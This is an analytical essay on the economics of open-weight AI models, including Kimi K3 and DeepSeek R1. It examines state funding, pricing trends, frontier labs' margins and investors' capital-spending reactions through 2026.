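Xi Jinping gave the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and promised that China would keep providing international public goods related to AI. His specific offers were modest and included 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, regional cooperation centers, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He didn't promise that the state would pay for frontier models or give them away.

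Observers disagree about why the Chinese government lets companies publish models as strong as K3. In the post onusoz reproduced, Ball guesses that about three-quarters of the explanation is that Chinese leaders don't take AGI seriously. He attributes the rest to China's aggressive exporting and to a shortage of chips for serving customers, which would make open weights an accidental result of American export controls.

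Lambert thinks Beijing watches the risks closely and hasn't found any serious enough to act on. He also expects it to seek wide adoption first and profit later, as it did with cars and solar panels (Interconnects). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes that China has a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology while there are no cheap American alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee calls this a deliberate strategy. It cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with international influence, and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break.

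Some evidence supports the chip-shortage explanation. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it couldn't serve them all. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says publishing the weights lets a company use computing capacity that others have paid for, though he doesn't think the shortage explains everything. The claim that Chinese leaders are blind to the risks looks weaker. Xi said in the speech that people must guard against losing control of AI, which Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls his first known mention of that danger for AI specifically.

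The motive affects how long the state would keep paying. A government that wants foreign customers to become dependent has reason to cover losses for years if it expects to charge those customers later. If open releases are mainly a response to the chip shortage, they could end when Chinese companies have enough chips to serve everyone themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

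Schaefer also mentions speculation that the rising cost of training will push Chinese companies to close their models so they can earn more from them. That pressure wouldn't exist if the companies expected the state to pay for their training runs.

### Washington, the Gulf and other public funders

The US government buys AI and funds research on it, but it leaves frontier training to companies. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category made up largely of drones and other vehicles. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department uses its supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research. The department announced more than $320 million for it that December, about 1% of the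 $30 billion cost of the training run in the earlier AGI example.

The administration has also said that it wouldn't rescue a lab. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other American companies would take the place of any that failed. OpenAI then said it wasn't seeking a guarantee. But Sacks was assuming that the other companies could still raise money, so his reason wouldn't apply if free models drove investors away from all of them.

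Gulf states and Singapore have invested directly in American labs. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first funders of OpenAI's Stargate data center project and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. Singapore's GIC was also a lead investor in that round. Qatar's sovereign fund has bought shares in Anthropic, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, put $3 billion into xAI.

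Sovereign wealth funds can wait longer for a return than a venture fund that has to repay its backers within about ten years. They may also want access to chips, data centers and expertise. But they have bought shares alongside private investors, and there is no evidence yet of what they would do if those investors left.

No government has announced that it is paying the full cost of a frontier training run, but some have paid for smaller ones. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained the open-weight model Falcon 180B in 2023, using about seven million hours of chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would have cost about $14 million. Swiss public universities trained another open model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer in 2025. Neither model matched the best closed models of its time.

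### What a national program could afford

Deborah Stine calculated for the Congressional Research Service in 2009 that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of US national output in their most expensive year. The table compares them with current spending on AI, assuming a US economy of $31 trillion and a Chinese economy of 140 trillion yuan.

| | Share of national output | Billions of dollars a year |
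|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | 124 (at today's US output) |
| China's draft data center plan, average year | 0.3% | 59 |
| China's national AI fund, spread over its 13-year life | 0.003% | 0.7 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capex planned in early 2026 | 2.1% | about 650 |

A government that spent the same share of national output as the United States spent on Apollo could replace only about a fifth of those four companies' capital spending. But it would only need to replace the part that pays for better models, since companies would still build data centers to serve customers. Such a program, at $124 billion a year, could cover either Anthropic's computing commitments through 2030, which average about $105 billion a year, or four $30 billion training runs a year.

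The United States could therefore afford to keep at least one lab at the frontier, but it might take years to decide to do so. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, and the Army didn't set up the Manhattan Project until 1942. A similar delay would slow AI considerably even if the government eventually spent as much as the investors had.

Governments might also fund different work. An army wants systems it can trust with classified data, and a research agency wants tools for science. Neither has the same need as a company to release a better general model every few months.

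### Ball's prediction of state-provided AI

In the post where he said that open models deter capex, Ball wrote that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state paying for AI and providing it as public infrastructure. He finds that prospect dystopian. He also says that when he worked in government, a surprising number of accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups would have trained models at a subsidy and given them away. They told him that AI couldn't progress any other way. He doesn't name them, so the story is hard to check.

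The prediction has a sound economic argument behind it. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be stopped from using it. Published model weights come close to this definition. Companies have little reason to produce public goods because they can't charge for them, so governments often pay for them, as they do for basic research.

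Running a model is not a public good, because two customers can't use the same chip at full capacity at once, and a host can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. A government could thus fund training and leave running the models to competing private companies, which would be far from communism. Governments already fund basic medical research and let drug companies sell the products. A parent company with another source of profit might also pay for open models, which would then not need government funding.

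Ball writes that every advocate of open weights he has met eventually concedes that open weights lead to state provision. Lambert is at least a partial exception, since he thinks the comparison with communism was mistaken.

Ball's two predictions also limit each other. If the state replaced all the private money that open models drove away, open models wouldn't slow frontier progress much. Both predictions can be right only if the state spends less than investors would have, starts later, or gets less progress for its money. Ball doesn't say which he expects.

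### Protecting margins instead of paying for training

A government can also support frontier labs by shielding them from cheap competition. Customers then pay for research through higher prices, and the cost never appears in a public budget.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), investigators also asked whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove.

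Two of the 12 recommendations described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) would affect closed labs in opposite ways. Barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with fewer competitors there. An American open-weight initiative would give them a new competitor, perhaps a more dangerous one, since customers who distrust Chinese models might use it. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have asked Trump to back low-cost American models. If he did so with public money, the government would help erode the margins that pay for frontier research.

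Administration officials had earlier discussed using the Commerce Department's Entity List to cut off several Chinese labs, and issuing an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, according to an Axios report that Interconnects quotes. Ball predicted a less direct approach, in which agencies publish vague warnings until banks and other regulated companies stop using Chinese models.

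Protection of this kind could be worth more to a lab than a government contract. A restriction that prevented a 20% price cut would have saved Anthropic $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is 33 times the maximum value of its $200 million defense contract. The benefit would come only from customers covered by the restriction, since a company in Brazil or Indonesia could still use Kimi K3.

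In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, possibly training it in secret, and use it for conquest or repression. A ban wouldn't prevent that or stop criminals from using Chinese open models. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

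Instead, he wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and action against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier.

The first two measures would also help Anthropic financially if they worked, because they would make followers slower. In the earlier example of a $4 billion model, lengthening the open-closed lag from four months to eight turned a loss into a large profit. Amodei's policies would therefore support investment in frontier models much as a ban would, but that doesn't show that his security concerns are insincere. He had held them for years before K3. Sacks has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules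 protect the largest companies from competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

### A run that investors refuse

The clearest evidence that governments would replace private money would be a state paying for a frontier training run after investors had refused to. The Chinese fund's stake in Moonshot doesn't qualify, because Moonshot had more offers than it had sought. The Gulf funds' purchases of Anthropic shares don't qualify either.

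OpenAI came closest to being refused funding when it scaled back its fundraising in the autumn of 2026, but it still raised money at a higher valuation than in March, so no government had to decide whether to step in. If a leading lab does cancel a training run for lack of money, the slowdown argument will depend on whether and how soon a government pays for it.

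## Whether open models have lowered prices and profits at the leading labs

The argument that open models slow investment in frontier AI begins with the claim that they force the leading labs to charge less. AI has become much cheaper, but mostly for tasks that older models could already do. The price of the best model on sale has fallen much less.

### The price of old capabilities and the price of the best model

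*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

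The price falls fastest soon after a capability appears, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At the initial rate, a capability costs about 25% of its launch price after four months, roughly when an open model catches up. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for new performance only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down. Open models aren't the only cause, since the cheap substitute in the o3 example was another closed model from the same company.

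The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the frontier labs' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. A lab whose costs fall as fast as its prices keeps the same percentage margin. But if both fall 13-fold, it has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same profit in dollars.

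Other methods find much slower price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Prices fell by about 10% a year for the same model and by about 52% after adjusting for quality. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index reflects prices across the market. Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate also depends heavily on how quality is measured. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by about two-thirds.

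The table shows list prices in dollars per million tokens. Sacra gives the November 2026 prices.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 15 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November 2026 | 2 | 10 |
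| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 4 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 10 | 50 |

Anthropic cut the output price of its Opus models from $75 to $20 in about 15 months, but it also introduced the more capable Fable at $50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $75 for output, 2.5 times the price of Sol. Customers who wanted the best model in late 2026 therefore paid about as much per output token as in 2023, for a far better product. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* described the same pattern in August 2026, when prices were falling for cheap and mid-range models while the most capable ones held steady or fell more slowly.

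K3 was cheaper than Sol for both input and output tokens in July. Compared with Anthropic's November prices, K3 costs 25% less than Opus 5.5 and 50% more than Sonnet 5.5. *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, points out that K3 costs more than three times as much as Moonshot's previous model.

Independent hosts could probably undercut Moonshot's price for K3. According to Wing VC, hosts made a profit charging $4 per million output tokens for an earlier Kimi model that uses 32 billion of its parameters to produce each token. K3 uses about 50 billion. If costs rose in proportion, a host could charge about $6.25 for K3, though the model's large memory needs would raise that figure.

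### What a finished task costs

PitchBook calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the tokens used by their price, then multiplying again by the number of attempts the model is likely to need. Here is an invented comparison that leaves out input tokens:

| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $30 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 20,000 |
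| Cost per attempt | $0.75 | $0.60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 80% |
| Expected attempts | 2 | 1.25 |
| Cost per completed task | $1.50 | $0.75 |

The open model costs twice as much per finished task, even though its tokens are half the price. Someone also has to identify failed attempts, which adds to the cost of using the less reliable model.

K3 had the same weakness at launch. It always reasoned at full effort, so it used 132 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, more than double the median. Wing VC reports that running all the tests cost about $2,700 with K3 and $6,200 with Anthropic's Fable 5, the most expensive model Artificial Analysis had tested. But K3 cost 71% more per task on average than OpenAI's Terra and three times as much as xAI's Grok 4.5. Both are closed models that scored below K3, so a customer who didn't need K3's full ability could save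 more by choosing one of them.

Cheaper tokens haven't always meant cheaper work, either. Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling over the period with usable data, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses Artificial Analysis' costs per task, found instead that a fixed level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Buyers can get that saving by switching to the cheapest adequate model, but those who move to each new reasoning model may save nothing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly distinguishes the high initial cost of newly possible tasks from the rapid fall that follows.

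### Who uses open models and who gets paid

Open models have taken over much of the usage on the OpenRouter marketplace. American labs' share of its tokens fell from about 70% in June 2025 to about 30% a year later, according to Wing VC. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens by mid-July 2026. Mozilla counted eight open models among the top ten in August.

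OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that the site can route requests to the cheapest provider, offers some models for free, and gets much of its traffic from a few models and apps. Its customers are developers who want to compare models, whereas a company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. OpenRouter is also small. An earlier Kimi model led its ranking with 1.88 trillion tokens in a week, while Google processes about 3,200 trillion a month across its products. At that weekly rate, the top model on OpenRouter would handle about 0.25% of Google's volume.

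Open-weight models have a much smaller share of the market when it is measured by spending. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many models. Wing VC reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens but less than 4% of the spending, while Anthropic accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending. This sample also leans toward software developers, who are among Anthropic's best customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that closed models handled 89% of large companies' AI work at the end of 2025, but that was half a year before K3.

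Open models can have a large share of tokens and a small share of revenue because their tokens are so cheap. If open models have a share s of all tokens, and closed tokens cost r times as much on average, the open models' share of spending is

s / [s + (1 − s) × r].

If closed models cost ten times as much per token, open models with 29% of tokens would get 3.9% of spending, which fits Vercel's data. With half of all tokens, they would get 9%. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. If the remaining 5% used as many tokens per request and cost ten times as much per token, closed labs would still collect about a third of the money.

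The price ratio between closed and open models is larger on Vercel than in list prices. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalog, found that closed models cost 5.6 times as much as open ones. If the ratio on Vercel had been the same, open models would have received about 7% of spending there. Developers on Vercel therefore seem to choose the cheaper of the open models, the more expensive of the closed ones, or both. This fits *State of AI*'s finding that people use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work.

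Open models could have cost closed labs substantial revenue even though they receive a small share of spending. If developers had bought all the open-model tokens on Vercel's gateway from closed labs instead, at closed-model prices, those labs would have earned about 41% more from the gateway. This figure is an upper limit, because much of the work wouldn't have been worth doing at ten times the price.

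Open models can also lower a lab's prices without taking any of its customers. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), a technology analyst's newsletter, argues that they don't need to win market share to set the price. A large customer could negotiate a discount on Claude by threatening to move to K3. The lab would keep the customer but earn less, and its usage data would not change. Companies had reason to bargain even before K3. In June 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* that businesses were becoming alarmed at their AI bills, and quoted a chief executive who called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". Any such discounts should show up in the labs' profits.

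### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's accounts show rapid growth and an uneven operating margin (the operating result as a share of revenue). The table uses figures from Sacra and Rijo, in billions of dollars. The computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from ratios that Sacra gives, and cover both research and serving customers.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
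|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | +8% | −3% |

In the amended prospectus that Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The short-term computing cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The donation charge used no cash and was unrelated to competition. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

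The adjusted operating margin is a better guide to competition because it excludes donations and stock-based pay. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, a drop equal to about $700 million of third-quarter revenue. If the short-term computing cost about 16% more than it would have under a long contract, the extra cost alone would account for the decline.

Price cuts could also explain most of it. Anthropic estimates that the cuts reduced its revenue by $600 million. If it had sold the same amount of computing at the old prices, that revenue would have raised its adjusted margin to about 18%. Customers would have bought somewhat less at the old prices, so the true effect of the cuts was smaller. Anthropic's explanation emphasizes the cost of chips, but its own figures are consistent with a real effect from prices.

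Anthropic was also paying extra for chips because it needed more capacity than it had under contract. A lab losing its customers to free models would be unlikely to do that. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They weren't leaving, though they may have been getting better discounts.

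Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth mainly on OpenAI. He thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive by comparison, that users disliked several versions of Opus, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable data, and claims that people use less AI in the summer. He doesn't list open models among the causes.

### OpenAI's margins and the price of a token

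OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, according to figures from The Information cited in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The margin reportedly fell because of the cost of serving people who don't pay. Only about 59 million of roughly 900 million weekly users had a paid subscription. Cheap competition may be one reason OpenAI keeps a generous free service, but Google's free Gemini app is probably a bigger threat to ChatGPT than open-weight models that most people can't run.

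The company's operating losses are much larger than Anthropic's. Its reported costs and revenue for 2025 imply an operating margin of about −160%. For the first quarter of 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report of about $5.7 billion in revenue and a margin of about −122%, or a loss of $7 billion. The margin improved as revenue grew, but this is weak evidence about prices because research spending accounts for so much of the loss.

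Gross margins on tokens sold to developers may be far higher than these company-wide figures suggest. Wing VC cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on these sales is more than 80%, compared with the 40% reported for the whole company in 2025. The figures differ partly because the company-wide one also covers free users and subscribers who pay a flat fee. Companies that host open models have an estimated gross margin of 40–45%.

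The difference matters in a price war because a lab with a higher margin can cut its prices further before it loses money. A lab with an 80% margin spends $2 to produce tokens it sells for $10, so if it halved its price, it would still make $3. A lab with a 40% margin spends $6 and would lose $1 after the same cut. If SemiAnalysis is right, open models could take much of the labs' profit while the labs still made money on each token. The labs would then have less money for training long before they had to stop serving customers.

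### Open models or closed rivals

The largest price cut on a leading model was a response to a closed rival. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close to o3's performance at a quarter of the price, as 心怡 recounts. In January, DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that matched OpenAI's earlier o1, but OpenAI still charged $40 per million output tokens for o3 before the June cut.

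A year later, the pressure to cut prices again came partly from another closed lab. In June, five weeks before Moonshot released K3, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering lower prices because it expected Anthropic to cut its own.

Anthropic's pricing of Sonnet 5 is harder to interpret. The company launched the model on June 30 at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and planned to raise it to $3 on September 1. PYMNTS reports that it cancelled the increase on August 10. Competition from either K3 or Luna could explain the decision. Moonshot had released K3 less than four weeks earlier at $3, the same price Anthropic had planned for Sonnet 5. Anthropic also had to compete with a cheaper Luna, which rose to third place on OpenRouter in the week ending August 18, while Claude Opus 5 was ninth.

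Some of the cheapest capable models were also closed. In July 2026, xAI charged $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5 and Meta charged $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1, both well below the $15 for Moonshot's open-weight K3. SpaceX and Meta can accept thin margins on models because they have other businesses, so the leading labs would have faced price pressure that summer even if Moonshot had kept K3 closed.

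Older data show some sign that open models affected prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found an irregular drop in prices around May 2024 and suggested that cheap open models may have lowered the price of the closed models that followed. It also noted that closed labs rarely reprice an old model. They tend to respond to competition by releasing a cheaper one, which makes it hard to tell why prices fell.

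Prices have broadly fallen fastest where open models compete most directly, as would be expected if open models were driving prices down. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class. But prices may have fallen faster for cheap models because they benefit most from better engineering. The Stochastic Parrot's analysis found that the gap between open and closed prices has not measurably narrowed since 2023. This is weak evidence against the idea that open models are pushing prices down, because the analysis counts every model equally regardless of use and covers only models still in the catalog.

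Open models have probably helped lower prices for routine work, and they give customers an alternative when they negotiate. For the best models, there is much stronger evidence of price pressure from closed competitors than from open models.

### Price rises at Chinese labs

The companies that publish open models also need money, and several have raised their prices. During a price war in China in May 2024, DeepSeek cut its price to about a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, Alibaba cut one price by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. 心怡 explains that large companies could afford this because cheap models brought customers to their cloud businesses, while start-ups lost money on every request.

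In January 2025, one of those start-ups, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, stopped training very large models from scratch, and the team that had trained them joined Alibaba's cloud division. This is the clearest case so far of what the slowdown argument predicts, but 01.AI was a small company well behind the frontier, and it competed with closed models as well as open ones.

The companies that remained began charging more. In February 2026, Z.ai raised prices by 67–100% with its GLM-5 model. In July, DeepSeek began charging double at peak hours for its best model. On August 16, it raised output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, according to Mozilla. Higher prices at busy times suggest that DeepSeek was short of chips. They also weaken the idea that Chinese labs will keep prices near zero indefinitely, though anyone with enough chips can still host the published weights for less.

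### Signs of real margin erosion

The strongest evidence that open models were reducing profits would be falling prices for the best models while computing power was plentiful. The current chip shortage helps keep the prices of Fable and Astra high, so those prices aren't proof that the labs would keep their advantage in a surplus.

Anthropic currently pays more for computing at short notice than under multi-year contracts. If companies had idle chips to rent out, short-term computing should become cheaper than long-term, which would be a sign that the shortage has ended.

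If open models had lowered the labs' profits, prices would have to have fallen faster than the cost of serving customers. The timing of the price cuts would help to identify the cause. If labs kept their prices up when a closed rival matched their models, and cut prices only when an open model did, open models would be responsible. OpenAI made its big cut to the price of o3 after Google, a closed rival, caught up.

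## What investors did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If investors expected free models to ruin a lab's profits, they could sell shares, demand better terms or refuse to pay for the next data center before those profits fell. The open releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave them a reason to do so. Share prices fell within days of both, but most of the largest companies then raised their spending plans.

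### DeepSeek R1 and the misread cost figure

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the founder of a hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released in preview four months earlier.

The cost surprised people more than the performance. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. According to V3's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which came to about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Many people still compared it with the whole budgets of American labs, which thezvi likens to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food.

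The gap is much smaller when similar costs are compared. Dario Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is several times DeepSeek's figure, not hundreds of times. DeepSeek also had large costs outside the final run. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion.

DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's US download chart a week after R1's release. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of about $589 billion in market value and then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

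Investors that Monday could have feared that good models would need far fewer chips than expected, or that labs would earn less because customers could get a good model for free. Only the second fear supports the argument that open-weight models slow investment, because a closed model trained just as cheaply would have raised the first.

The share price moves fit the fear about chips better. Nvidia and the power companies that hoped to supply data centers fell the most, while Meta rose about 2% and Apple about 3%, as one would expect if investors thought AI would become cheaper to use. Investors could not sell OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose profits were most at risk, on the stock market because neither was listed.

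The big companies didn't cut back. On January 3, 2025, Microsoft had announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the year to June 2025, and it kept to that plan after the crash. On February 4, Alphabet announced a $75 billion budget for 2025, when analysts had expected just under $60 billion. Amazon followed two days later with about $100 billion. Companies don't draw up budgets of this size in a week, so these companies had probably settled most of the increase before R1 came out.

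The increases later in the year are better evidence, because the companies had had time to react by then. In July 2025, Alphabet raised its spending plan to $85 billion. Its finance chief said the money was primarily to meet demand from cloud customers, according to the technology site techyes. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $412 billion in 2025, up from about $250 billion in 2024.

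Anthropic's fundraising is an unusually direct test of R1's effect on investors, because the company was already negotiating when R1 appeared. In early January, the press reported that it was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion. In March it raised $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion. If R1 had convinced investors that models would stop making money, they should have invested less, or at a lower valuation, than they had discussed in January. At the end of March, OpenAI announced a deal for up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double its valuation of $157 billion the previous October.

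### Kimi K3 in a falling market

Moonshot, a company with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Days earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs lacked the computing power to reach the frontier, The Decoder reports. In blind tests, developers preferred K3 to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

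K3 was less surprising on broader measures. thezvi reports that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capability index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Share prices should react only to news investors did not expect, so a model on the trend line shouldn't move them much, however good it is.

Share prices fell much less after K3 than after R1. On Friday, July 17, the Nasdaq lost 1.4% and Nvidia 2.2%, though the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost 7.3%. Choe (2026), in *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*, treats K3 as one more shock to investors who had worried for weeks about high share prices and uncertain profits from AI. The main US index of chip stocks ended the day more than 20% below its recent peak, the usual definition of a bear market (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market*, 2026),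 but it was already down more than 18% before trading opened (卜, *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻”*).

K3's effect is hard to isolate even on single shares. Alphabet fell about 4.5% the day K3 launched. thezvi lists the drop among the possible reactions to K3, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) attributes it to reports that Google had delayed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026) mentions other pressures that day, including oil prices, the war with Iran and South Korea's first interest rate rise since 2023.

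Professional investors disagreed about how much K3 mattered. Andrew Tyler of JPMorgan told clients that it had made a bad situation worse. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs described the fall as deleveraging, in which investors sell some of the shares they bought with borrowed money to reduce their debts. He also warned that the era of expanding computing power might be ending, because K3 suggested that scale was no longer the only way to win.

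Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data came closest to Lambert's argument. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone quote him as saying that open models would put pressure on the frontier labs' prices. He thought K3 could be a bigger shock than R1 because the industry had built so much more since then. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, replied that K3 changed little for computing, since running it well takes a rack of Nvidia equipment costing $4–6 million. Semafor similarly said that K3 was good news for Nvidia's shareholders and a worry mainly for the labs.

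### Spending plans after K3

Alphabet reported its results six days after the launch. It raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, and its finance chief said the company still couldn't get enough computing capacity (SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026)). On its earnings call, Alphabet (2026) announced that it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The new run is more relevant to the slowdown argument than total capital spending is, although Alphabet must have planned it before seeing K3.

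Shareholders were less enthusiastic than managers. Alphabet's shares fell after the announcement, partly because its earnings were slightly below forecasts. A week later, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and its shares fell more than 7% in late trading, while Microsoft lowered its forecast and its shares rose by as much as 8%. *微软证明AI开始赚钱，Meta继续豪赌* (刘, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed its lower forecast partly to accounting changes, and that fast growth in its cloud business also helped the shares. *Trust, not price, will decide US-China AI race* (The News International, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said neither Chinese shock had changed his bet on who would win.

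By October the plans had hardly changed. Microsoft cut another $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity, not because it wanted less. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

The table shows the companies' planned capital spending for 2025 and 2026, and the third column shows what they actually spent in 2025. The last two rows show the labs' valuations. All figures are in billions of dollars.

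| | Before R1 | Feb–Mar 2025 | End of 2025 | Before K3 | July 2026 | Oct–Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | no figure | 100 | 131 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | no figure | 75 | 91 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | no figure | 60–65 | 72 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 80 | 118 | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Four companies | – | 315–320 | 412 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |
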